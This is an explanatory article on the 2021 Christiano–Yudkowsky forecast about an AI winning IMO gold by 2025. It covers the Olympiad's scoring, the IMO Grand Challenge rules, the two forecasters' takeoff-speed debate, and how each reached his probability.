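# The Christiano–Yudkowsky wager on an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025

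## What was the wager, and what does a gold medal at the Olympiad require?

The Christiano–Yudkowsky wager was a disagreement about how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world contest for school students, by the end of 2025. In November 2021, Paul Christiano put the probability at 8% and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Both men study the dangers of advanced AI. They staked their credibility as forecasters but no money. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind (2025) each reported a system that had scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold.

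The two numbers came out of a longer argument about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. Christiano wrote them up in early 2022 in a post titled *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The event he specified was that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. A reader then opened a question about it on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. People on such a market trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens, so the current price is an estimate of the event's probability.

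### The two forecasters

Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem. According to Rob Wiblin's introduction to Christiano's 2026 lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, his main job is now leading that nonprofit. From 2024 to 2026 he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, which he still advises. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI.

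Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was a researcher there in 2021. MIRI's current biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, gives co-founder as his only role at the institute. It describes him as a founding researcher of the alignment field who helped popularize the idea that AI could cause human extinction. An older MIRI biography describes him as a decision theorist and the institute's senior research fellow.

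Christiano had competed in the IMO himself, for the United States in Madrid in 2008. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for that year lists him with 23 points: full marks on problems 1, 4 and 5, two points on problem 2, and none on problems 3 and 6. He came 116th of 535 and won a silver medal, as the Mathematical Association of America, MAA (2008), also reported. The minimum score that year was 22 points for silver and 31 for gold.

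### The contest

The Olympiad began in Romania in 1959 and now draws teams from about 110 countries. Each team has up to six contestants, all under 20 and not yet at university. According to the IMO, they sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Contestants may use rulers and compasses, but not calculators, books or notes.

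Every solution has to be a proof. Some problems ask for a number or a formula, but a correct answer without a proof gets at most one point, according to Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks progress in AI. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, each team's leader and deputy leader assess their own students' scripts, coordinators from the host organisation assess them independently, and the two sides agree on a whole number from 0 to 7 for each problem. If they cannot agree, the dispute can go as far as the jury, which consists of the team leaders. There are six problems, so the maximum score is 42.

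The jury also chooses the problems, and it aims for 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6 as the order from easiest to hardest. Each day opens with an accessible problem and closes with a very hard one. In 2024 most contestants solved problems 1 and 4, about a third got full marks on 2 and on 5, and very few solved 3 or 6. Epoch AI thinks a competent mathematics undergraduate might find the first problem of a day routine, while the last is sometimes very difficult even for professional mathematicians. Christiano's two zeros in 2008 were on problems 3 and 6.

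### Where the line for gold falls

There is no fixed mark for a medal, because the jury sets the boundaries after the contest. At most half the contestants may receive medals unless two thirds of the jury vote for more, and the ratio of gold to silver to bronze must be roughly 1:2:3. Gold therefore goes to about a sixth of that half, which is why people usually say that about 8% of contestants win it. The actual share varies because many contestants finish on the same score and the jury cannot split them. In 2021, 52 of 619 contestants won gold (8.4%), and in 2025, 72 of 630 did (11.4%). Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, reports that since 2015 the leaders have debated and voted on bar charts of how many medals each option would produce, without seeing the corresponding scores, so that they are less tempted to favour their own students.

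The threshold therefore depends on how well several hundred teenagers did on that year's paper. According to the IMO's *Results*, gold required 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. A contestant with four complete solutions, worth 28 points, and no other points would have won gold in 2021 but missed it by one point in 2024. In 2025 gold required the equivalent of five complete solutions.

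Four complete solutions, worth 28 points, were enough for gold in 2015, 2017 and 2021, three of the ten Olympiads before 2025. They would not have been enough in any of the wager's four contests, where the thresholds were 34, 32, 29 and 35. Christiano's forecast was specifically about gold, and he wrote that a silver medal would earn Yudkowsky no credit, so a machine scoring 28 points would have settled the question in some years and left it open in others. Just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" for AI because the threshold changes from year to year and reflects what people find hard, which may not be what machines find hard.

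### Two kinds of proof

Contestants write natural-language proofs, which use ordinary mathematical prose and symbols and can leave small steps to the reader. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a contestant can write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and note that their sum is 2(*m* + *n*). A formal proof of the same fact is code in a language such as Lean. The code has to declare what kind of numbers *m* and *n* are, use an exact definition of "even", and justify regrouping 2*m* + 2*n* by an established rule or a routine that applies one. A program then checks every step. If it accepts the proof, readers can conclude that the statement follows from the axioms without having to trust the prover.

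That certainty makes the formal route attractive, because prose from a language model can look right and still contain a subtle flaw that takes an expert to find, as the essay *AlphaProof and the IMO* points out. But somebody has to translate each problem into the formal language before the machine can start. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that the developers of the theorem prover Aristotle did this by hand for every problem of the 2025 Olympiad. Problems that ask for an unknown quantity add a further complication, because a formal theorem normally has to contain the answer. Problem 3 of 2025, for example, asks for a constant, which is 4. For problems of this type, the developers first had a language model propose candidate answers.

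Writing Lean is also a separate skill, which language models can lack even when they can do the mathematics. *LEAP* (2026) compares the two skills on 60 Olympiad-style problems that experts had translated into Lean. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve the problems in prose but did much worse at formal proofs, especially on the harder set, even with 128 attempts at each problem. A rule that requires Lean is therefore a different test from one that accepts prose. AI developers have had success with both approaches. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) attributes the silver-level result of 2024 to systems that used formal verification and the gold-level results of 2025 to models that worked in natural language.

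### Hard for people, easy for machines

Many Olympiad problems have an elegant solution that is hard to find and an ugly one that is difficult only because it is long. Contestants usually need the elegant one because they have only four and a half hours for three problems, but a computer can work through the long one.

Inequalities are one example. A sum of squares is never negative, so anyone who can rewrite the difference between the two sides of an inequality as a sum of squares has proved it. Finding the right squares by hand may be hopeless, but a program can search for them. One commenter under Christiano's post cited problem 3 of the 2005 Olympiad, which was in one of the two hardest slots. The commenter said it would have a one-line formal proof if somebody had written the search routine beforehand and the squares were small enough to find in time. Christiano agreed that such inequalities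 were a real problem for using the contest as a yardstick, though he thought the organisers had become much less likely to put them in the hardest slots.

Geometry has a similar weakness, because one can place a figure on a coordinate grid, turn each condition into an equation, and work through the algebra. Another commenter, a former IMO silver medallist who had served on the jury of a comparable contest, wrote that the IMO jury does not worry about such a method if it would take a good contestant more than a few hours. A dedicated program could still use the method, however long it would take a person.

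The clearest example comes from 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean, solved problem 6, which almost no contestant managed, but failed on problem 5, which about a third of them solved. Epoch AI examined how it solved problem 6, which concerns a function with a given property. A person would build up general facts about the function, but AlphaProof applied the property over and over until it had a long, tedious analysis of cases. Problem 5, in combinatorics, could not be approached this way, because a solver had to grasp the structure of the situation before making any progress. Daniel Selsam, one of the researchers behind the IMO Grand Challenge, had described this obstacle to Quanta Magazine (2020). He said that a key step in many Olympiad problems is to "play around with it and look for patterns", and that it is not obvious how to tell a computer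 to do that.

### The IMO Grand Challenge

The wager borrowed its rules from this challenge, which a group of scientists associated with Lean announced around late 2019. Their aim was to build an AI that could win a gold medal. To avoid arguments over marking, the group proposed a "formal-to-formal" version of the contest, in which the AI receives each problem in Lean and must return a proof in Lean. *Formalizing IMO Problems and Solutions in Isabelle/HOL* (2020) also describes this version.

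The IMO Grand Challenge page also proposes other rules. The machine gets the same time as human contestants, four and a half hours for each set of three problems, but may use any amount of computing power. It may not query the internet. Lean must be able to check each proof within ten minutes, roughly the time a human judge spends on a solution. The developers must release the system as open source, in an easily reproducible form, before the first day of the Olympiad. This also helps ensure that the system has not already seen the problems.

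Finally, the machine gets no partial credit, so it can score only in multiples of seven. In 2024 a student could reach the threshold of 29 with four complete solutions and one additional point, but a machine would have needed five complete solutions. A machine would also have needed five at every other Olympiad the wager covered.

The group called all this "only a preliminary proposal", and nothing firmer followed. By May 2021 Jason Rute, a participant in the Lean community's online discussions, had concluded that the challenge was at heart just whether a computer can win gold (Lean community, Zulip Chat Archive, 2021). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard later told a newcomer that the challenge was "basically an inactive idea from many years ago" (Lean community, Zulip Chat Archive, 2024). After the 2025 results, another participant remarked that nobody had ever officially established formal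 rules (Lean community, Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

In the November 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky objected that the open-source requirement in the draft rules was a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make the forecast come out false even if the technical capability existed. He said that he would stand by more than 16% for the capability itself by the end of 2025. In his write-up, Christiano applied the challenge's "time controls etc." to both forecasts but did not specify which other rules he meant to keep.

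## What were Christiano and Yudkowsky arguing about?

Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI will go from having a modest effect on the economy to transforming the world. Both expected AI to eventually become far more capable than people and feared the consequences, but they disagreed about the years before that point. Christiano thought a gradual takeoff was more likely, in which AI first grows into an enormous industry that everyone can see. Yudkowsky leaned towards a hard takeoff, in which a decisively powerful system appears with little warning while the economy still looks ordinary.

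Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mostly in an online chat between September and November 2021, and the transcripts are part of the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations. In the 14 September transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky goes through Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* passage by passage, and the two then debate it. They continued on 20 and 21 September with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts the arrival of advanced AI, and again in November, with comments from several other researchers.

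### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

In the essay, Christiano defined a gradual takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Christiano put recent world growth at 3–4%, a rate at which output takes about twenty years to double. He therefore expected the world to spend several years growing at about five times its usual pace before output doubled in a single year. But in a comment under the November transcript, he gave a probability of about 30% to a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, and 10–20% to the more extreme kind of future that Yudkowsky had in mind.

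Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one, which would already be useful enough to be changing the world. Developers also have a financial reason not to wait, he says. If it is worth raising some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was worth raising half as much to train one that could transform the world, and profiting from it in the meantime.

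In November he restated this as two generalisations. The first was that when many people are working on a problem and making slow, steady progress, giant jumps are surprising and account for little of the total progress. The second was that many people will generally be working on a problem if solving it is worth a lot of money. He thought big jumps happen mainly where few people have tried, because the first serious effort finds all the easy improvements at once. He offered both generalisations as descriptions of what is typical, and expected AI to follow the pattern of semiconductors, solar panels, cars and aircraft.

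Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI, the process that many people expect to drive a sudden takeoff. Suppose human researchers double AI capabilities every year. AI takes over the research when it becomes about as fast as they are, so the first doubling under AI control might take six months and the next three months. Progress speeds up dramatically, but from a familiar pace. Christiano thought an AI that could improve itself explosively in two hours would come years after one that needed two years to do it. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but not about the length of the gap.

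### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepted that every breakthrough has precursors, but he argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have close to 95% of the effect, or even 10%. His standard example was the nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction dies out, but in an almost identical reactor where the factor is 1.001, it grows until something stops it. He pointed out that physicists in Chicago had a very nearly critical reactor an hour before they achieved the first self-sustaining reaction, and it did very little.

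Yudkowsky considered human evolution the most important case. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery of humans but far less than a tenth of the impact on the planet. He concluded that a small change to a brain can open up a very wide range of abilities at once, and that AI developers might come across a similar change. Christiano had already argued in his essay that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every AI system as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that this gives a reason why AI might differ from evolution but does not show that it will, and that the human case still proves such jumps are possible.

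He also doubted that earlier systems would earn enough to show up in world output. He argued that regulation keeps much of the economy from using new inventions, so that researchers can, for example, design a vaccine in a day but then wait years for permission to sell it. An AI could design houses that nobody is allowed to build, or drive well on 99% of roads and still be nearly worthless. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until the world ended abruptly. Christiano and Cotra answered that factories, chip design, logistics and software face far fewer of these barriers, and that the early stages of rapid growth would happen there.

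Christiano relied heavily on trends. Yudkowsky thought that "trend lines permit anything", because it is too easy to choose one that fits once the outcome is known. If the world went the way he feared, he said, some survivor would fit a curve to the last three years and announce that everything had been on schedule. They argued about Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, in which Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power and concluded that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough for a humanlike mind before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky thought Moravec was right about the hardware but wrong about everything he inferred from it, since human-level AI had not arrived by 2010. Christiano read the book as forecasting human-level AI for around 2030, which on Yudkowsky's own expectations would make Moravec one of the most accurate forecasters of his time.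 Yudkowsky objected that one could choose afterwards whether to count the supercomputer date or the personal computer date.

Christiano asked Yudkowsky for technologies other than nuclear weapons that had made such a sudden difference. Yudkowsky named the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. Christiano replied that aeroplanes had to become much better before they mattered, and that aviation became an ordinary industry as they improved. Even the atomic bomb, he said, took years and tens of billions of dollars, and came from a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He accepted that Yudkowsky was thinking of advanced AI as an innovation, while he was thinking of it as an industry.

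Historical comparisons could not settle this, because Yudkowsky was "straight-up expecting AGI to be different" from most technologies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky believed that general intelligence has a core that starts to work only when enough of its parts are in place, and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, lacked it. Christiano did not think any such core was missing, and he expected larger successors with routine improvements to reach human level smoothly. Neither man had a direct way to test in 2021 whether such a core exists.

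### AlphaGo

They did have past results to argue over. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, beat a professional in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Yudkowsky regarded this as a break in the trend that had surprised almost everyone. He said that nobody in the field had announced a year earlier that programs were about to overtake professionals, and that skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee. He had not disagreed with the forecasters at the time, but he counted the surprise against people who expect smooth progress. He had also said that those who accepted arguments like Christiano's get "caught flatfooted".

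Christiano replied that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. He used "stone" to mean a fixed difference in Elo rating, a scale that converts the gap between two players into the stronger one's chance of winning. In 2012 the best programs played at the level of a strong amateur. The version of AlphaGo that first beat a professional came about four years later and was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones due to additional computing power, so it was close to the trend.

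The later program AlphaZero was a harder case for Christiano. DeepMind's ratings put it about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of 200 points a year, that gain would have taken sixteen years, but it took about five, which put AlphaZero eleven years ahead of schedule. Christiano subtracted at least two years for faster hardware and allowed for the fact that games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences at the top. He had first said that AlphaZero was five years ahead of its nearest competition. After this calculation, he raised his best guess to ten and conceded that ten "is just a lot bigger than 5".

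Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had looked for a unit that would make the past appear predictable. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. The graph therefore cannot have been drawn to fit AlphaGo's result, but its date does not show that anyone used it to predict that result. Yudkowsky said he would be impressed if Christiano had made that prediction himself, and asked whether he was on record. Christiano offered to search his old comments. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he himself could not have said in 2015 that Go in particular would break above its trend.

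The more important part of Christiano's answer applied whatever the size of the jump. Before AlphaGo, individual programmers and small groups had set the standard in computer Go. DeepMind then brought in a large team and a great deal of computing power, and his two generalisations would lead us to expect a jump when that happens. He did not think the same could happen with advanced AI, because by then companies would have invested trillions of dollars and the easy gains would be gone.

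Yudkowsky thought this assumed too much about where the money would go. He pointed out that the software industry was already investing billions when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but hardly any of that money was going into programs that play Go. AI companies might likewise spend a trillion dollars while the decisive system came from a strange prototype that received little of it. The two men could agree on nearly every fact about AlphaGo, including that it was a big jump in a field where few people worked, and still draw opposite lessons from it. They disagreed about whether the path to the most powerful AI would be as neglected as Go had been.

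### EfficientZero

In the autumn of 2021, a new result seemed to offer a fresher test. EfficientZero, a program built on DeepMind's earlier MuZero, learned to play Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play, whereas MuZero had trained on 200 million. On 3 November, Yudkowsky suggested that the result might be "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". It concerned what he saw as the main line of research towards AGI, and he believed DeepMind had put serious effort into that research. But he warned that MuZero seemed to have reached higher scores, so the frame counts were not directly comparable.

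The raw numbers differ by a factor of 2,000. The writer Gwern gave a more useful comparison, estimating that the earlier method would have needed about four times as many frames as the new one to match its results. Christiano thought that unremarkable. By his rough count, methods in this area had improved fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain was in line with the recent past. He also found that the previous record for learning from so little data belonged to SPR, a program from a small academic group, rather than to MuZero. EfficientZero largely combined SPR's way of predicting the game with MuZero's way of planning ahead.

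He said a big advance would have surprised him if DeepMind had worked hard on this particular measure in 2020 and made little headway. In that case, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of making one. The evidence suggested that DeepMind had not worked hard on it. Beth Barnes, another participant, heard from a friend at DeepMind that the company had tried the key technique before it was concerned with learning from little data, found that it did not help, and then ignored it for a while. DeepMind also published a similar method almost immediately, so it was not far behind the outsiders.

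Yudkowsky replied that, whatever the size of the gain, if Christiano could excuse a jump because nobody had worked hard on the problem for two years, then the last step to AGI might also come in an area that nobody had worked on for two years. Christiano agreed that his view assumed that the work leading to transformative AI would be in the mainstream. He expected it to attract far more effort than language models did in 2021, and language models were already far more competitive than learning Atari games from little data. He said it would seriously challenge his view if a clever idea from an uncrowded field produced a big commercial application.

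A commenter under the transcript objected that Christiano could always save his position by redrawing the boundaries of the field. Powered aeroplanes were an uncrowded field when the Wright brothers began, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. After a sudden takeoff, somebody could likewise say that AI had been crowded but the technique that worked had not. Christiano answered that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. In an important field, people notice it and invest in it well before it catches up, so observers can see the gap closing. This answer makes his claim easier to test because it implies a warning period, but it leaves open how big a field must be to attract that much attention.

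Yudkowsky eventually conceded the argument over EfficientZero. On 5 November Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked why the discussion had continued once the estimated gain fell to fourfold. Yudkowsky said he had first thought the gain was tenfold or a hundredfold, and that a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software and did not challenge Christiano's view at all. Three weeks later Christiano claimed credit, saying that the gain had turned out smaller than Yudkowsky first believed, that DeepMind had similar results, and that DeepMind seemed not to have cared much about this measure. He said he would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view if only one of these three things had been true. Yudkowsky agreed that Christiano had won "a Bayes point", which a forecaster earns by having given a higher probability to what happened.

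Yudkowsky added that even in a world where progress comes in jumps, most weeks contain no jump, a qualification that applies to any single test of the two views. In such a world, Christiano would win a little credit in most weeks, and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two. The size of this jump was also uncertain. Gwern had extended a line on a graph to estimate it, and the lead developer of EfficientZero told Yudkowsky that the team had not measured the figure systematically.

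### Why they could not find a bet

Christiano had wanted a bet from the first evening. He objected to being told that reality kept surprising people like him when Yudkowsky would not predict the next surprise. He offered to forecast almost anything, including benchmark scores, industry revenues, wages and robotics, and to let Yudkowsky bet against him. He thought he would usually win.

Yudkowsky's difficulty was that he expected much the same as everybody else for the next few years. Both he and Christiano would extend a trend that had two years of data behind it. Yudkowsky thought that some trends would break upwards but did not know which. "I don't think I know numbers," he said, and he described the future as mostly unpredictable with a few rare exceptions. When Christiano forecast that the chip-maker Nvidia would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI, Yudkowsky had no opposing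 forecast. Christiano also expected good real-time machine translation in 2024, mostly free from Google and earning little, and this fitted Yudkowsky's expectations too.

Income from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, looked like a more promising subject for a bet. Christiano expected it to quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He might bet on "literally anything else" against a precise forecast from Christiano. Christiano wanted to bet on whether income would pass a single threshold, because only big jumps in value would surprise him more than they would surprise Yudkowsky. Both also saw flaws in income as a measure, since programmers might adopt a good tool slowly and competition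 might keep its price far below its value.

Cotra suggested betting on several benchmarks at once. If Yudkowsky expected more upward breaks than Christiano did, he could bet on the number of breaks without predicting which benchmarks would have them. She mentioned MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and asked whether he would accept six benchmarks if one was too risky. He was interested in the principle but did not take the bet. He worried that he and Christiano would both start from whatever a good general forecaster would say, so their predictions would never differ enough for a bet to be worth accepting. Cotra also noticed that his position was less modest than he made it sound. He expected powerful AI sooner than she and Christiano did, which ought to make some events before 2030 more likely on his view.

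Their clear disagreements were about events that would come very late. Christiano thought the world economy would very probably grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would fit Christiano's view much better than his own. Christiano noted at once that "you don't get to win until doom", since Yudkowsky could not win a bet against such growth until the world ended without it.

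Spending had the same drawback. Christiano estimated that the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chip manufacturing, research and data centres, would cost roughly $10 trillion. Yudkowsky would begin to see weak evidence for Christiano's view when individual projects passed $50 billion, and he guessed that a $10 trillion total was about twenty times more likely under that view than under his own. They also considered factories that build factories, and AI that passes a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. The factories would have been evidence for Christiano's view, but only late. The Turing test was no help because neither man expected an AI to pass it until the world was already changing beyond recognition.

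### Why mathematics offered a way out

On 14 September, Christiano had named a disagreement that did not involve the economy. He thought Yudkowsky's view implied that AI would go quickly from much worse than people to much better, whereas he himself expected it to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. He was not sure they could turn this into a bet.

A week later, after more questions from Cotra, Yudkowsky made what he called a weak general prediction of the same kind, that the time between an AI's first success at a narrow task and its surpassing the best humans would keep shrinking, as it had from chess to Go. To test this, they needed a task with something like an Elo scale that could rate both machines and people. Programming was hard to use because Codex did only part of a programmer's job. Christiano suggested wages as a rough scale of human ability. He also suggested that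 he could forecast how long AI would take to go from "median high schooler" to "IMO medalist", and Yudkowsky could bet against him.

Yudkowsky said "possibly". He feared that somebody would collect data on how long such climbs had taken in the past and find that the times were shrinking, and that he and Christiano would then both extrapolate the same trend. Christiano expected the climb to take years rather than decades, so they agreed that it would be fairly quick, but they could still disagree about how likely it was to be finished by a particular date.

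Theorem proving avoided most of the problems that had ruled out the other proposals. A proof is right or wrong whether or not anyone pays for it, so slow adoption or regulation could not hide a jump in ability. The Olympiad ranks people on the same problems every year, which allowed the comparison with humans that Yudkowsky had asked for. An AI could also win a gold medal long before the economy doubled in four years or the world ended, so either man could gain credit while it still mattered. With a deadline of 2025, Yudkowsky did not have to forecast a particular path, only to think a fast climb more likely than Christiano did. In November, Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano put it at 8%.

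## How did they arrive at 8% and 16%?

Yudkowsky got 16% by doubling a public forecast that somebody had just shown him. Christiano started at about 1% and moved up to 8% over several comments, mainly because he looked at old Olympiad papers. They did this in the comments under the September transcript, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published that November.

### The first figures

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed translation, chatbots and self-driving cars without agreeing on a bet. Theorem proving came up almost in passing. Christiano thought it might become a useful bellwether because it lets researchers assess large models without spending billions of dollars on training. Yudkowsky replied that he might be more optimistic than Christiano about theorem proving, as a source of amazing demonstrations rather than profit. He asked what Christiano thought theorem proving should not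 be able to do within five years.

Christiano said he would draw roughly straight lines through results like those of GPT-f, an earlier OpenAI theorem prover built on a language model. The two big unknowns for him were how much easy progress remained before theorem proving caught up with other uses of language models, and how hard the existing benchmarks were. He guessed that about two orders of magnitude remained and that the benchmarks were fairly easy. He concluded that the IMO Grand Challenge was "significantly more than 5 years away". His median guess, after almost no thought, was that in five years automated solvers would solve 10% of the problems on the Olympiad's shortlist, the pool from which the jury picks its six. The estimate excluded geometry and inequalities in three variables.

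Yudkowsky suspected that theorem proving had a lot of unused potential. The current algorithms looked slightly odd to him, and he thought the field might be missing a new idea, like the combination of neural networks and tree search that had made AlphaGo possible. He said he "would not be surprised at all" by a run of shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023, followed by an AI meeting the IMO challenge in 2024. He also asked whether this would count against Christiano's view. He could imagine Christiano explaining it afterwards as the natural result of replacing a 700-million-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one, in a field where nobody had spent much money.

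Christiano answered that a win in 2024 would surprise him "at something like the 1% level or maybe even more extreme". He thought easy gains and much higher spending could bring huge progress, but not that much. He said his forecast was hard to derive from a trend line because the field was so young and the date so far off. He said this was the kind of prediction he had been asking for, but he wanted a number from Yudkowsky too, because if Yudkowsky only meant 2%, they would do better to argue about something more likely.

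### Doubling the Metaculus forecast

Meanwhile, another commenter had found a public forecast of roughly the same event, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many forecasters. According to the commenter, it gave the challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, with a median date of 2039. The commenter thought this would make a great bet, since Yudkowsky could show that his model outperformed a lot of people.

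Yudkowsky first gave 16% as a minimum, writing, "My probability is at least 16%." He added that he would have to think more and look at any existing metrics before he could say how much higher he would go. He later said he had seen the Metaculus forecast, thought "lol wut" and doubled it, and that he was making no prediction about whether Christiano was below 16%.

The two forecasts were for slightly different events, because the Metaculus question requires the winning system to be open-source, a condition Yudkowsky rejected. He said he would accept a result on past Olympiad problems if there was a set available that the system had not trained on. Christiano did not care about open source either, and he was not very worried about their ability to judge whether a system had simply learned the test.

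The condition makes it hard to tell how far Yudkowsky was from the forecasters. Christiano thought that a system good enough to win was unlikely to be open-source or easy to reproduce. If the forecasters had taken this into account, their 8% would imply a considerably higher chance that an AI could win, whether or not it met the condition, so Christiano judged them closer to Yudkowsky than to himself. But Matthew Barnett, another commenter, guessed that most of them had not noticed the condition.

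Barnett also thought the bet would look better if it concerned something that Yudkowsky considered more likely than not. He suggested finding a lower rank that Yudkowsky expected an AI to reach by 2025 and Christiano did not. Yudkowsky replied that it would be very hard to find anything in the next five years that he thought 75% likely and Christiano thought 25% likely. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, explained that Yudkowsky spread his probability over a wide range of outcomes, so a 16% chance of enormous progress did not mean that he gave more than 50% to moderate progress.

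Yudkowsky based his 16% on a general belief that a field like this one could suddenly take off, and he seems to have had no particular theorem prover or trend in mind. In the same discussion, he described such events as "very hard to predict".

### From 1% to 4%

When he saw Christiano's 1%, Yudkowsky said that such a drastic difference made him nervous. Hearing it had probably moved him somewhat towards Christiano, but he thought they should compare the estimates they had made before influencing each other. He asked how much later the deadline would have to be for Christiano to reach 5%.

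Christiano thought a little more, still without looking at any problems or at the state of theorem proving, and raised his figure for 2024 to perhaps 2%. For the end of 2025, he said less than 4%. Yudkowsky could treat 4% as Christiano's prediction unless Christiano said otherwise before the end of 2021.

Yudkowsky then asked how much warning Christiano expected to get. He had often heard sceptics say that something would not happen for five, ten or twenty years, and he thought they kept saying so until about two years before it happened. Except in the most obvious cases, he did not believe anyone could rule out a development more than two years ahead. He asked whether Christiano would be able to say "for all I know, this could happen within four years" more than four years before it did.

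Christiano said that the longer and more robust a trend he had to work from, the further ahead he could be pessimistic. Theorem proving had very little trend to work from. Hardly anyone had invested in it, so developers could increase computing power by several orders of magnitude and probably still had many easy improvements to find. He expected to become less confident as systems got closer to the challenge. But if spending rose from $1 million to $1 billion without bringing them fairly close, he might become much more confident, because the easy gains would be gone and further progress would be more predictable.

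Christiano also said he was trying to ignore everything he knew about what AI laboratories were planning, though he admitted that nobody had any particular reason to trust him to do so. Until earlier that year, he had been at OpenAI, which was working on theorem proving.

### Ten old papers

At Ajeya Cotra's suggestion, Christiano clarified that his 4% was specifically for gold. He guessed that a modest effort without any deep learning could solve 5–10% of Olympiad problems. With modest progress in deep learning and a fairly serious effort, 20–40% would not surprise him. That is one or two problems out of six, and he remembered gold as usually requiring five. But he was relying on memories from 2008, and said he would do some basic research if this was going to be one of a handful of bets they made.

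He then looked at a few recent papers and found that he had significantly underestimated how often four solutions were enough for gold. Next he went through the Olympiads from 2011 to 2020, imagining "a very impressive automated theorem prover" and asking whether it could win gold at each.

| Year | Solutions needed (no partial credit) | Christiano's verdict | His reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 4 | Seems possible | Problems 3 and 6 both look open to brute force |
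| 2012 | 4 | Tough but possible | 3 and 6 look hard, but it can skip both |
| 2013 | 5 | Probably not possible | 2 seems very hard and 6 hard |
| 2014 | 5 | Probably not possible | Likely to fail on 6 and on either 2 or 5 |
| 2015 | 4 | Seems possible | 6 is probably hard; 3 has an even chance of being simple for a machine |
| 2016 | 5 | Probably not possible | 3 and 6 look hard, and 2 and 5 could easily go wrong |
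| 2017 | 4 | Tough but possible | 3 looks out of reach and 6 hard; 5 may be hard too |
| 2018 | 5 | Tough but possible | 3 is probably hard, though easier for a machine than for a person; 5 may be hard |
| 2019 | 5 | Tough but possible | 3 seems hard but not unimaginable; 5 may be straightforward |
| 2020 | 5 | Unlikely | Probably fails on 3 or 6, and could slip on 4 or 5 |

He counted four papers as unlikely, four as tough but possible, and two that he could imagine a machine passing. The threshold made a large difference, since a machine would have needed five solutions on all four unlikely papers but only four on the two most promising ones, 2011 and 2015. "Overall this was much easier than I expected," he wrote. Many problems still looked really hard to him, but in a fair number of years a machine could skip those and still win.

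Christiano also considered the kinds of problem. He thought that a machine could solve most geometry problems and three-variable inequalities without much intelligence, along with many equations where the unknown is a whole number or a function. He noticed that the jury quite often put a geometry problem in position 3 or 6, which would let a machine solve one of the problems that most contestants can't.

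The wager also covered several contests, so an AI needed only one favourable paper. If two papers in ten are as favourable as 2011 and 2015, by Christiano's count, the chance that at least one of four random papers is that favourable is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Christiano did not write out this calculation himself. Somebody still had to build an AI that could take advantage of a favourable paper, and he thought this would take a surprisingly impressive system.

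He also thought the effort might grow. If DeepMind or OpenAI tried seriously, he thought they would be fairly likely to earn at least an honourable mention, which goes to contestants who solve one problem completely but win no medal. They would also have a reasonable chance of bronze. The publicity might then encourage a larger project, which could try for gold or wait for a year with an easy exam.

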